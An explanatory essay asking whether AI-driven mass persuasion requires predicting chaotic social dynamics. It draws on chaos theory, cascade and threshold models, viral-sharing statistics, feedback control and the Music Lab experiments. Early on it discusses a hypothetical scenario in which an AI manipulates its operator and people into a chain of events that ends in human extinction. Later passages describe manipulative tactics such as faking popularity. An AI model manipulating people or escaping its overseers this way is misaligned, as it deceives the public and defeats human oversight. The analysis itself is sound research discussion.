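# Does AI mass persuasion depend on predicting chaotic social dynamics?

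## The question and the ideas behind it

Mass persuasion is the attempt to change what large numbers of people believe or do, usually through messages such as advertising, election campaigns, public health drives and propaganda. Language models, which are AI systems that can write and converse, add a new way to do this because one system can hold separate conversations with millions of people at once. Researchers disagree about how much power this gives to whoever directs such a system, or to an advanced AI with aims of its own, partly because they disagree about whether mass persuasion requires predicting how a society will react. Some hold that societies are too unpredictable for anyone to manipulate, however intelligent. Opinions spread in cascades, where people adopt a view because others did, posts go viral or go unnoticed for no visible reason, and campaigns provoke backlash. Others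 reply that a persuader doesn't need to foresee any of this. If a message moves people a little in a known direction on average, a persuader can move more people by sending it to more of them, without forecasting how the crowd will behave.

### The argument from chaos

*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), written mainly by Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, states the sceptical position clearly. They criticise a kind of story that circulates among people who worry about AI. In it, an AI confined to a computer says something to its operator, who then takes a slightly different tone with the next person they meet. This sets off a sequence of events too intricate for any human to follow, which ends with tiny factories able to kill everyone. Heninger and Johnson admit that they never found the story in print and that few people's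 views rest on it. The story is still useful as a pure case of a plan that depends on predicting people, because every step is one particular person's reaction to another and a wrong guess at any step ruins the rest.

Chaos makes such guesses fail. In a chaotic system, as Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, explain, uncertainty grows exponentially with time. Write ε for the error in the first measurement and λ for the rate of growth. After a time *t* the error is roughly ε·e^(λt), and the forecast stays useful only until that error reaches some tolerable limit Δ, which happens at about

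T = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/ε).

Better instruments and more computing power shrink ε, but the time over which prediction works grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. If errors double every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only about ten days. Quantum physics also forbids perfect measurement, so ε can't shrink indefinitely. Weather is the standard example of limited predictability. Simulations of the atmosphere are good for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess from historical averages. No amount of intelligence can remove a limit of this kind, and Heninger and Johnson expect a long chain of human reactions to run into one at some point.

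AI Impacts' other argument is about manipulating one person. One way to do this would be to build a working copy of the person's brain, try many sentences on the copy, and use the one that worked best. AI Impacts thinks chaos may rule this out. Neurons can behave chaotically, with errors typically growing on a timescale of less than a second, so even the most accurate copy that physics allows would soon diverge from the original in whatever the brain does chaotically. The manipulator would then have to rely, as people already do, on rules of thumb drawn from imagining themselves in someone else's place. An AI might find better rules than people have, but AI Impacts considers it plausible that the limit on how well such rules can work is fairly low.

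The group qualifies this by granting that people are often predictable, that some processes in the brain are not chaotic, and that others are chaotic but have stable statistics. It names an obvious check, how far the most capable human brainwashing has ever got, but says it had not made it. Heninger and Johnson also think chaos obstructs "precise, long-term control" over a person, which is a much more ambitious aim than getting one voter in fifty to change sides.

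In 2022, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman made a related claim in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They expect AI to outdo people at work that others can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software, but to have a much smaller advantage in setting strategy for a company or a country over years. They argue that inherent uncertainty grows the further ahead one looks, until no forecast beats a simple baseline that takes only modest ability to produce, and extra intelligence helps little beyond that point.

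Their evidence is a table of cognitive scores for Swedish men, taken from army entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average and economists about 1. Chief executives of firms with 250 or more employees scored 0.85, members of parliament 0.7 and mayors 0.6, although those chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman reason that if raw information processing were the key to long-range leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent, which they don't. They are also sceptical about "social manipulation" in particular, because anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy knows how little an advantage in intelligence helps. That argument is about stubbornness and doesn't depend on whether social dynamics are chaotic.

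AI Impacts sympathises with this argument but disagrees with parts of it. It argues that predictability depends on how chaotic a system is rather than on length of time, since some systems stay predictable for centuries and others for seconds. In a chaotic setting, each further increment of intelligence brings less benefit, but the skill needed for the best possible performance does not fall, because finding good rules of thumb and learning to use them is hard. The Swedish scores might also reflect a need for charisma in chief executives, if firms must trade some intelligence to get it. AI Impacts also thinks it unlikely that people aided by narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, since humans are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

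Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make a more recent version of the argument, without the vocabulary of chaos, in *AI as Normal Technology*. They propose that some tasks have an "irreducible error" and that people already perform close to that limit. They name two such tasks, forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own interest, and predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at either. A reply, *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026), cites Forecasting Research Institute figures that put language models ahead of the median member of the public and about 20% behind the best human forecasters, with parity projected by mid-2027 if the trend held. Parity alone would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who say only that nobody can get far beyond the trained human level. They also list forecasting and persuasion as separate skills, and an AI could be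 poor at forecasting but good at persuasion.

### The argument from averages

The opposing view starts from that separation. In the discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* on LessWrong, a forum where people debate AI risk, one commenter granted that chaos prevents anyone from forecasting a specific person's exact thoughts days ahead, but added that nobody should have expected to do so. Another pointed out that a capable system asked for a plan would produce one that does not rely on predicting unpredictable things. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects more generally that arguments of this form prove too much. If a superintelligence cannot achieve much because plans need prediction and chaos is common, then by the same reasoning humans cannot achieve much either. Yet humans do achieve things, including advertisers and party organisers, who have never had a working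 copy of anyone's brain.

Persuaders rely on regularities in how people respond on average. Suppose a town is about to vote on a new tram line, and a ten-minute conversation raises support among participants from 50% to 52%. A campaign that holds 100,000 such conversations gains about 2,000 supporters. It cannot tell which 2,000 people it won over, and it doesn't need to. It needs to know that the conversation works on average and to have a way of reaching people.

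The campaign might have to predict any of three things. The first is one person's response, such as whether Anna, who runs a shop on the proposed route, will vote yes after her conversation. The second is the average response of a group, meaning the difference in support between people who had the conversation and similar people who did not. The third is the path of collective opinion, which includes whether the tram becomes widely discussed, whether the local paper takes a side, whether shopkeepers organise against it, and how all this affects the result of the vote.

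The argument about copying brains concerns one person, Anna. The argument about long chains of reactions concerns the path of collective opinion, or at least a plan that depends on that path at every step. Neither applies directly to the average response of a group, and Heninger and Johnson say that in relatively simple chaotic systems the statistics can be predictable when single outcomes are not. For example, an almanac can give the usual rainfall for a month next spring, even though nobody can say whether it will rain on a given afternoon.

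They attach a condition to this. Some chaotic systems also drift, so their statistics change unpredictably, and some can settle into several different patterns of behaviour depending on how they start. If public opinion were like that, a conversation that gained two points in March might gain nothing in October, after a scandal about the tram company. The argument from averages therefore assumes that average effects hold steady across the times and places a persuader cares about. Settling whether they do requires experiments rather than reasoning about chaos, and a campaign can run a new experiment in October.

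The relevant kind of study is the randomised experiment, in which researchers decide by lot who receives a treatment. Any later difference between the groups that isn't due to chance is then caused by the treatment, and that difference in mean outcome is the average effect. Studies of prediction usually report R-squared instead, which is the share of the variation in outcomes that a model accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). R-squared can be close to 0 even when the treatment has an effect. Suppose people rate the tram from 0 to 100, their ratings typically lie about 25 points from the mean, and the conversation adds two points for the half who have it. Predicting ratings from who had the conversation then gives an R-squared of about 0.0016, which is useless for guessing what Anna thinks, but a large enough experiment would still clearly detect the two-point effect.

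### Chaos, randomness and path dependence

People who call society "chaotic" often mean only that it is hard to predict. Something can be unpredictable in several ways, and these have different consequences for a persuader.

With plain randomness, such as throwing dice, no one can predict the next result, but errors do not compound, and over many throws they largely cancel out. A chaotic system can follow fixed rules with no randomness, yet a tiny difference at the start grows until it decides the outcome. Path dependence means that the final outcome depends on early events, which may be accidents. If two equally good restaurants open side by side, the first few diners may choose on a whim and later ones may join whichever room looks fuller, so that within a month one restaurant is thriving and the other has closed. Nobody could have predicted the winner on opening night, though almost anybody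 could after a week. A small push at the start, such as seating a few friends in the window, might have changed the result. In a chaotic system, by contrast, watching the first week does not make the later course any easier to predict at long range.

Nobody has shown that societies are chaotic in the technical sense. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) finds its clearest evidence of chaos at this scale in road traffic, where flow can vary chaotically. It also reports some signs of chaos in financial markets but advises scepticism about them, because chaos is hard to tell from noise with so many variables, and traders who found a pattern would eliminate it by trading on it. For society at large, AI Impacts claims only that a mixture of chaotic and non-chaotic behaviour is plausible. Barak and Edelman also say they are not using the word in its full formal sense and mean only that outcomes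 are sensitive to starting conditions. That weaker property is enough to defeat many long forecasts, but without a measured growth rate for errors, nobody can calculate how far ahead public opinion can be predicted. AI Impacts adds that someone might still be able to control unpredictable people by continually correcting their course quickly enough.

### Persuasion, manipulation and the sum

Persuasion, in the strict sense, means giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. Manipulation means getting a result by bypassing or deceiving their judgement, for instance with invented facts, a false identity or pressure applied to a known weakness. *Don’t Panic (Yet)*, a review of the evidence on generative AI and elections, treats persuasion as an essential part of democracy because it lets societies settle disputes without force. A single conversation can contain both, such as nine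 sound arguments and one made-up statistic, and an average effect alone does not show which of them changed people's minds. Whether the change harms the person is a separate question. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction covers only persuasion against self-interest, and they object that tests of AI persuasion often ask for no greater sacrifice than stating an opinion or giving a £20 bonus to charity.

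For either kind of influence, the effect on a whole population comes to a short sum:

**total shift = (share reached × average effect × share of the effect that lasts) + spillover − backlash**

If the tram campaign talks to 20% of voters and raises support among them by 5 percentage points, and half of that gain lasts until voting day, the bracket equals 0.2 × 5 × 0.5, or half a percentage point across the town. Spillover is the change among people the campaign never spoke to, such as Anna's husband. Backlash is movement against the campaign's aim. A measured average effect already includes backlash among the people the campaign spoke to, so the last term should count only backlash among the wider public.

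Political scientists have long divided the problem in a similar way. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) borrows John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. In its simulations, AI persuasion cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including exposure, against $100 for ordinary campaign methods. But ordinary methods were much easier to scale, because few voters would talk to a campaign's chatbot, and the study concluded that chatbots did not yet pose a substantial threat to democracies. *Don't Panic (Yet)* is sceptical for similar reasons. It argues that audiences are hard to reach, and that people who meet new information tend to move towards it only slightly and seldom for long. Both papers' doubts rest on the numbers inside the bracket being small, not on chaos.

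A persuader can estimate everything inside the bracket beforehand by running an experiment, waiting a few weeks to see how much of the effect lasts, and counting how many people the campaign can afford to reach. Spillover and public backlash are harder to estimate because they depend on how people respond to one another. If they are small compared with the half point, the tram campaign can ignore them. But if the local paper reports that the friendly strangers were chatbots, and the story lowers support for the tram by two points, the campaign ends with a net loss of a point and a half, even though every estimate inside the bracket was correct.

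## What the models say about effects that add up and effects that spread

Mathematical models help with the part of the sum that is hard to estimate before the tram campaign, because they show how changing one assumption, such as whether people copy their neighbours, affects the total.

### Independent responses and shared shocks

Suppose the tram vote takes place in a city of a million voters, each with a 0.50 chance of voting yes. A persuader raises that chance to 0.52 for everyone, and nobody influences anybody else. The expected number of yes votes rises from 500,000 to 520,000. For *n* independent voters with probability *p*, the standard deviation of the count is √(*np*(1−*p*)), which is about 500 votes here. The gain is the difference between the counts in a treated city and an untreated one, so its standard deviation is √(500² + 500²), or about 700. The persuader therefore gains between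 18,600 and 21,400 votes in 19 cases out of 20. Any one voter remains hard to predict, since a bet that Anna, the shopkeeper, will vote yes wins 52% of the time instead of 50%.

This also works when voters differ. If some respond strongly and others hardly at all, the expected total still depends only on the average response, and the total varies slightly less by chance than it would if everyone responded equally.

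The assumption that voters decide independently is unrealistic, because a scandal at the tram company or a rise in fuel prices moves many of them at once. If the correlation between any two voters is ρ, the variance of the count grows by a factor of 1 + (*n*−1)ρ. A correlation of 0.0009, too small to detect by studying pairs of neighbours, increases the standard deviation from 500 votes to 15,000. That is 1.5 percentage points of the yes share, or 3 points of the margin between yes and no.

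A shared shock makes the result uncertain but doesn't cancel the persuader's effect. If the scandal lowers support for the tram by 3 points with or without the campaign, the campaign still adds as much support as it would have without the scandal. The persuader can't tell whether that will be enough to win. Suppose the best forecast of the margin is a tie, with a bell-shaped uncertainty whose standard deviation is 3 points, and the persuader reaches half the voters, which adds 1 point to the yes share and 2 to the margin. The chance of winning rises from 50% to Φ(2/3), or about 75%, where Φ is the share of a bell curve lying below a given number of standard deviations. The persuader gets this increase without forecasting the scandal, but still loses about one time in four.

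The same push helps much less in a lopsided vote. If the tram starts 6 points behind, 2 points raise its chance of winning from about 2% to 9%. A persuader choosing where to spend money therefore wants to know which votes are close, and ordinary polls show this roughly. Spreading the effort over many votes also makes the total number of wins more predictable. Someone who adds 2 points in each of 100 tied votes can expect to win about 75 of them, give or take 4, as long as the shocks to each vote are independent. A national scandal that affected all 100 at once would make the total much less predictable.

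### People who learn by watching others

Copying can make a crowd's choice hard to predict even when everyone behaves sensibly. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) contains the standard model. For example, farmers might decide one after another whether to plant a new seed that is equally likely to be better or worse than the old one. Each farmer runs a private test that gives the right answer with probability *p*, say 60%. Each can see what earlier farmers planted but not their test results, and tosses a coin when the evidence is evenly balanced.

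The first farmer follows the test, so the second can work out its result from the first farmer's choice. If the second test agrees, the second farmer makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two tests cancel and the second farmer flips a coin. Suppose both plant the new seed. The third farmer then knows that the first test was favourable and that the second probably was. An unfavourable third test cancels the first, but the second farmer's choice still favours the new seed, leaving a 53% chance that it is better. So the third farmer plants it whatever the test shows. The fourth farmer realises this, learns nothing from the third's choice, and faces the same decision on the same evidence. The same is true of everyone after that, so the cascade never ends by itself. If the first two farmers choose differently, their choices cancel and the third is in the same position as the first.

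Suppose the new seed really is better. After two farmers, the chances are:

- right cascade: *p*(1+*p*)/2 = 0.48
- wrong cascade: (1−*p*)(2−*p*)/2 = 0.28
- no cascade yet: *p*(1−*p*) = 0.24

When no cascade has started, the next pair has the same odds, so the crowd ends up wrong with probability 0.28/(0.28 + 0.48), or about 37%. This is hardly better than a single farmer with one test, who is wrong 40% of the time. After ten farmers, the chance that no cascade has begun is below 0.1%. If 100 farmers had pooled their test results and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong only about 2% of the time.

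If a persuader promotes the better seed by raising the tests' reliability from 60% to 65%, the chance of a wrong cascade falls from 37% to about 31%. Much like the 2-point push in the tied vote, this changes the odds but doesn't guarantee the outcome.

Reaching the right people early does far more. Bikhchandani and colleagues argue that a "change agent" who wants a community to adopt something does best by persuading its first and best-informed member, without the others knowing. In the 60% example, securing the first farmer raises the chance that everyone plants a better seed from 63% to 93%. If the seed is worse, the chance that everyone plants it anyway rises from 37% to 81%, and securing the first two farmers makes it certain. The persuader doesn't need to forecast the crowd's behavior, but does need to find out who decides first. In real communities, people rarely decide one after another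 in full view of everyone, and the economists say it is often unrealistic to assume that the first person is wholly decisive.

A little evidence can break a cascade that started from little evidence, because a million followers may be relying on what two people found. One piece of public information, even if it is slightly weaker than a single private test, is enough to make people consult their own tests again. With tests that are right 75% of the time, the crowd settles on the better option in 81% of cases. This rises to 86% if an average of one extra test result per 1,000 people becomes public, and to 98% with ten. To keep a false cascade going, a persuader would have to stop such information from coming out.

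Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a possible real cascade in a New Mexico village, where hybrid corn yielded three times as much as the old variety. The share of 84 growers planting it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% two years later because the villagers disliked the taste. The case shows how quickly a community can reverse its choice, but the growers may simply have learned from eating the corn, without a cascade.

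### People who wait for others to act

People also follow others because acting alone is risky. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) gives each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. He imagines 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would follow the first person and the riot would end with one rioter, even though a survey would find almost no difference between the two crowds.

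In general, if F(*x*) is the share of the crowd with a threshold of *x* or less, and *r* is the share already rioting, the share rioting one step later is F(*r*). The riot stops growing when F(*r*) = *r*. Granovetter also tried thresholds that followed a bell curve with an average of 25. As he raised the standard deviation to about 12.2, the final number of rioters rose slowly to about 6. Just past that point, the number jumped to nearly 100. Chance in who turns up can matter as much. If crowds of 100 gather at random from a city whose thresholds run evenly from 0 to 99, about half will produce no rioters or exactly one.

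This means that adding up the effects on individuals doesn't give the effect on the crowd. Suppose a leaflet makes everyone in the second crowd slightly bolder, so that each person needs one fewer companion. The riot grows from one person to 100. In a crowd with a wider gap in its thresholds, the same leaflet would not change the size of the riot. An experiment on isolated individuals could measure the leaflet's effect on thresholds perfectly and still be of little use in predicting the size of the riot.

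The direction of a message's effect is easier to predict than its size. If the message lowers some thresholds and raises none, F is at least as high everywhere as before, so the final number of rioters can't fall. Someone who just wants more people to act can therefore send the message without knowing where the gaps in the thresholds are, though it may add no one or bring in everyone. If the message also makes some people more reluctant, the number can fall, because one of them may be the person on whom the rest of the chain depends.

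Part of the fragility comes from assuming that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let simulated people occasionally act too early, hold back or drop out, with an average error rate of 3%. At Granovetter's critical point without errors, participation spread to nearly everyone in about a quarter of the crowds of 100 and stalled in the rest. With errors, it reached everyone in all of these crowds within 25 steps, because someone eventually acted before their threshold was met and set off the people who were waiting. Crowds of 1,000 took about 10 steps, while crowds of 10 remained hard to predict.

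However, errors made other crowds less predictable. A rigid crowd with too few instigators would reliably have stayed quiet, but with errors, an accidental instigator sometimes set off a riot. Macy and Evtushenko did not test their model on real crowds. As evidence that early choices can sway a crowd, they cite the Music Lab, an experiment on how songs become popular.

### Messages that people pass on

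Sharing online is often closer to a branching process, in which each sharer brings in a random number of new sharers, independently of everyone else. If the average number is *m*, one sharer leads to an average of *m* more, who lead to *m*² more, and so on. The average chain therefore has 1 + *m* + *m*² + … sharers, which equals 1/(1−*m*) as long as *m* is below one.

The sizes of individual chains vary widely around this average. If the number of new sharers follows a Poisson distribution, which is standard for counts of independent rare events, the variance of a chain's size is *m*/(1−*m*)³. When *m* is 0.9, the average size is 10 and the standard deviation is 30. About 41% of messages get no further than the first person, while a few reach hundreds of people.

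A persuader who starts 10,000 separate chains can still expect 100,000 sharers, give or take 3,000. The expected total grows in proportion to the number of chains, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number.

| New sharers per sharer | Average chain | Standard deviation | Total from 10,000 chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 20,000 ± 200 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 100,000 ± 3,000 |
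| 0.95 | 20 | 87 | 200,000 ± 8,700 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 995 | 1,000,000 ± 99,500 |

The table also shows that errors in estimating *m* matter more when *m* is close to 1. A persuader who expects 0.9 and gets 0.95 reaches twice as many people as planned, a difference far larger than the 3,000 due to chance. Around 0.5, the same error of 0.05 changes the total by only about a tenth.

In *Viral Marketing for the Real World*, Watts, Peretti and Frumin (2007) advise companies to buy a large first audience and make the message easy to pass on, without counting on it to go viral. A petition for gun control started with 22,582 people and reached 54,172, although each participant brought in only 0.58 others on average. In a detergent campaign, each participant brought in just 0.04 others on average, but the campaign still gained about 40,000 people because it began with nearly a million.

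In another test, an agency bought some 30,000 views for seven advertisements on the Huffington Post, a news site, and received about 189,000 more through sharing and free publicity. One advertisement accounted for 74% of the extra views, but the other six still reached almost three times their paid audience. These are favourable examples, since Watts, Peretti and Frumin chose successful campaigns to describe. Frumin had also developed the sharing software, and Peretti was a founding partner of the Huffington Post. The figures are for people reached, who may not have changed their minds about anything.

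Real sharing fits the branching model fairly well in some respects. In *Branching process descriptions of information cascades on Twitter*, Gleeson, Onaga and colleagues (2020) reconstructed 7,736 chains of posts about Ireland's 2015 referendum on same-sex marriage and 39,547 chains of posts containing web links. Each sharer led to an average of 0.46 new sharers for the referendum and 0.90 for the links, and these averages stayed roughly constant from one generation to the next, as the model requires. Typical chains are probably smaller than those studied, because both collections left out posts that nobody shared and widely shared links were more likely to be collected.

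The Poisson assumption did much worse. A few sharers brought in very many others, so the distribution had a heavy tail, with far more extreme values than a Poisson distribution would have. When the general formula for chain size uses the curve that Gleeson and colleagues fitted to the web links, the range for the total size of 10,000 chains widens from about 3,000 to about 20,000 either side of 100,000. The total is still usable for planning, but it is much less exact.

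Averaging works badly when tails are heavier than this. *Universality, criticality and complexity of information propagation in social media* (Notarmuzi, Castellano and colleagues, 2021) analysed 905 million events on six platforms, including Twitter, Telegram and Weibo. It grouped posts with the same tag into bursts of activity and found that the share of bursts of size *S* fell roughly as *S*^(−9/4). If that pattern held for bursts of any size, burst sizes would have a finite average but an infinite variance. Making the average ten times more precise would then take 100,000 times as many bursts, instead of the usual 100 times. The number of users limits the size of real bursts, and a burst can contain many separate chains, so this result is a reason to be careful about extremes but can't simply replace the ±20,000.

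Averaging also assumes that the chains don't affect one another. If a platform changes its ranking system, *m* changes for every chain at once, and 10,000 chains then protect a persuader no better than a few would. Chains can also reinforce each other. Notarmuzi and colleagues found that about half of the tag histories they examined were a better fit for complex contagion, in which people join only after several acquaintances have done so. Tags about music and television mostly spread by single exposures, while those about political and social controversies showed signs of complex contagion. The independent branching model is therefore least reliable for the topics that political persuaders care about.

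If *m* rises above one, the formula for the average no longer applies. When sharing follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.5, about 42% of chains die out, and the others keep growing until they run short of new people. *Information Cascades in Feed-based Networks of Users with Limited Attention* (2015) estimates *m* at between 1.1 and 12.1 for four Twitter hashtags, most of them about American football. Those estimates are rough, and during a big game people may post the same hashtag without having seen anyone else use it. A persuader who starts thousands of chains at 1.5 can be almost sure that some will take off, but how far those spread depends on the size of the audience and how soon it loses interest, neither of which is in the formula.

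### Steering by feedback

In all these calculations the persuader acts once and then waits. Someone who can look at the results and act again needs much less foresight. Suppose support for the tram drifts away from the campaign's target and the gap doubles every day. A campaign that starts with an error of 0.1 points and does nothing is about 100 points off after ten days, so its forecast is useless. Suppose instead that it measures the gap each morning to within 0.1 points, forecasts only one day ahead, and applies a correction that cancels the gap it expects by then. Only the measurement error is left uncorrected, and it doubles once before the next measurement, so support stays within 0.2 points of the target indefinitely.

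A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay called chaotic systems "steerable systems". The sensitivity that makes long forecasts fail also lets a tiny push have a large effect later, so an agent that knows the system's state and rules could direct it with very little force. Another commenter gave the example of pinball, where an expert keeps the ball within reach of the flippers without calculating its whole path.

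Dubé and Després (1999), in *The Control of Dynamical Systems*, recount a disagreement over whether unstable processes could be controlled. Around 1950, the mathematician John von Neumann expected that people would learn to control them. In 1985, the physicist Freeman Dyson replied that small pushes on a chaotic motion lead only to other chaotic motions. Then Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed how to turn chaotic motion into a regular cycle by making small adjustments to a single setting, and laboratory experiments soon confirmed this.

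Their method uses the many repeating cycles that chaotic motion typically contains. These cycles are all unstable, so the system passes close to one and then veers off. The controller first records the system's motion, picks a cycle and estimates how the system moves near it. It then waits for the system to come close to that cycle, since a chaotic system keeps returning near places it has been before. When it does, the controller changes the setting slightly, in proportion to the system's distance from the cycle, so that the next step lands on the cycle or on a path leading to it. The controller repeats this at each pass, making smaller corrections as the system gets closer.

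The controller needs to know how the system behaves near the cycle, but does not need a full model. *Control of chaos in the vicinity of the Earth–Moon L5 Lagrangian point* (2015) applies such methods to keeping a spacecraft in orbit. It attributes their success with turbulent fluids, chemical reactions and electronic circuits to the fact that they don't need a full model. Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1992) also found a way to shorten the wait by using the system's sensitivity to direct it to a target, even with some noise.

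These results show that some chaotic systems can be controlled, but not that anyone can control a society. A circuit has a setting that an engineer can adjust and a state that instruments can measure repeatedly, and the method steers it onto a cycle that already existed. Nobody has found such cycles in public opinion, and a persuader usually wants a particular result, which may not be among them. The more general point about measuring and correcting still applies, within limits.

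Delay is the most damaging of them. If the tram campaign's measurements arrive five days late, each error doubles daily for six days before the correction works, so an error of 0.1 points grows to 6.4. In *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994) addressed the same problem in physical systems that change faster than anyone can measure and adjust them. They calculated each correction one or more cycles in advance, which requires some of the forecasting that feedback was meant to avoid.

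Measurement is also much noisier in politics than in a laboratory. A random poll of 1,000 people has a standard error of about 1.6 points on the yes share, so it can't reliably show whether yesterday's message gained half a point. Reducing the error to a quarter of a point takes about 40,000 respondents. A persuader can avoid part of this problem by running randomised experiments, which compare messages directly without tracking the whole city. But these experiments won't reveal a shift in the general mood that affects both groups alike.

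Opponents can also make corrections. In the same online discussion, one objector argued that people who get faster feedback can cancel a cleverer rival's pushes with much less intelligence, and can make themselves hard to steer by making some decisions at random. The objector added that control over a chaotic system lasts only while the interventions continue. In the tied tram vote, an opposing campaign that also moves the margin by 2 points returns the chance of winning to 50%.

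A fixed voting date limits how much feedback can help, because the last correction has to take effect before the vote. Suppose the 3 points of uncertainty in the margin build up through independent daily shifts over the final 30 days. A campaign that can make its last correction five days before the vote still faces about 1.2 points of uncertainty (3 × √(5/30)). If it can keep the tram 2 points ahead until then, it wins about 95% of the time, compared with 75% for a single 2-point push made without feedback. Holding that lead may take far more than 2 points of persuasion, and the campaign cannot respond to a scandal that breaks the night before the vote.

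## Experiments that run the same crowd several times

Models in which people copy one another imply that identical crowds can produce very different outcomes. Real events can't confirm this, because each happens only once. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) uses Harry Potter to illustrate the problem. Eight publishers turned down the first book before it sold millions of copies. Its success may have been partly luck, or the publishers may simply have misjudged a book that readers were always going to love. To find out, someone would have to rerun history several times from the day of publication. If the book succeeded every time, its qualities would explain its success, but if it sometimes flopped, chance must have played a part.

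Nobody can do this with Harry Potter, but researchers can do something similar on a small scale by randomly dividing a large group into several "worlds" that start out the same. People in one world can't see what happens in the others.

### The Music Lab

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website where 14,341 people, most of them from a site popular with American teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands. Visitors picked a song from a menu, rated it while it played, and could then download it for free. The site assigned some visitors to an independent world, where the menu showed only the names of bands and songs. It assigned the rest to one of eight worlds where the menu also showed how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Downloads in the independent world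 therefore measured each song's appeal to people who couldn't see what others had downloaded.

The researchers ran this design twice, with different visitors. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, which made the download counts easy to overlook. In the second, the eight worlds listed the songs in a column with the most downloaded at the top. Each of these worlds had about 700 visitors, and each independent world had about 1,400. In the grid, visitors had about a 20% chance of listening to the song that was currently most popular and a 7% chance of listening to a song of average popularity. In the sorted list, the chances were almost 50% and 5%.

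Salganik and colleagues defined a song's success as its share of the downloads in its world. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which reflects the average difference in share between two songs and runs from 0, when all songs have equal shares, towards 1, when one song gets every download. The independent worlds had coefficients of 0.24 and 0.19. The worlds with visible counts ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 in the grid and from 0.45 to 0.56 in the sorted list.

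Salganik and colleagues measured a song's unpredictability by how much its share of downloads differed from one world to another. If a song gets 2% of the downloads in one world, 4% in a second and 8% in a third, the three pairs of worlds differ by 2, 4 and 6 points, and its unpredictability is the average, 4 points. They averaged the differences across all 28 pairs of the eight worlds, then averaged the results over the 48 songs. For comparison, they split the independent world into random halves 1,000 times. In both experiments, songs' shares differed more between worlds with visible counts than between halves of the independent world. Unpredictability was also about 50% higher in the sorted list than in the grid, although chance would produce a difference that large about 6% of the time.

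The most appealing songs still rarely did badly and the least appealing rarely did well, but otherwise a song could finish almost anywhere. Because the same songs and equivalent audiences had produced different results, Salganik and colleagues concluded that there are "inherent limits on the predictability of outcomes", however skilled or well informed the forecaster is.

Salganik and Watts later estimated how much good market research would have helped. Guessing that all 48 songs would do equally well in the sorted list gave a total error of 0.77, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Knowing every song's share in the independent world reduced the error to 0.65, an improvement of only 16%. In a third experiment, with 2,930 older and more international participants, the same knowledge reduced the error by 38%. Knowing how the songs had done in one of the third experiment's worlds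 reduced the error in predicting the second experiment by only 2%.

These results show that knowing the songs and the audience as a group isn't enough to predict the outcome. They can't show whether knowing exactly which visitor would arrive next and how that person would react would be enough. But AI Impacts argued that this kind of knowledge about individuals may be unobtainable.

Songs' success was more consistent when averaged across worlds. A song's average rank across the eight worlds of the first experiment had a correlation of 0.93 with its average rank in the second. Salganik and Watts suspect that over thousands of worlds, average success would follow appeal closely. A record company that improves a song can therefore expect it to do better on average, even though it can't count on a hit in any particular market. Whoever designs the list can also concentrate downloads on a few songs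 without knowing which songs those will be, as sorting the list did in all eight worlds. Besides layout, the experiments differed in their visitors, 36% of whom were women in the first and 74% in the second, but the researchers doubt that this affected the results much.

Social influence also made winners easier to spot once people had started choosing. Ormerod and Glass (2009), in *Predictability in an 'Unpredictable' Artificial Cultural Market*, proposed waiting until the mean number of downloads per song was more than 10% above the median, a sign that a few songs were pulling ahead, and then picking the leader. In the eight sorted lists, this happened after about 4% to 6% of all downloads. The song in sole lead at that point went on to win in four of them, and the winner was among the joint leaders in at least two others. In the grids and the independent worlds, no sole leader identified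 this way went on to win. They also tried the rule on the two list worlds of the third experiment, where it picked the winner in one and the runner-up in the other. Because early observation helps, the Music Lab looks more like path dependence than chaos. A persuader who can't name the winner beforehand may still recognise it in time to support it.

### False popularity

If early popularity matters so much, a persuader might fake it. Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested this by letting two new worlds run normally for a while and then inverting their rankings. The most popular song swapped positions and download counts with the least popular, the second most popular with the 47th, and so on. Visitors who arrived afterwards downloaded the promoted songs more often than their appeal warranted. The false ranking also weakened the link between appeal and popularity and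 reduced total downloads, presumably because it led people to songs they didn't like.

The best songs recovered, however. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reanalysed the data and found that 20 of the 24 swaps had favoured the less appealing song. In all 20 cases, that song's advantage shrank as the experiment went on. The swap had moved the top song to the bottom of the list, where visitors had to scroll to see it, but among the later half of visitors it got more downloads than the song that had taken its place, 75 to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other.

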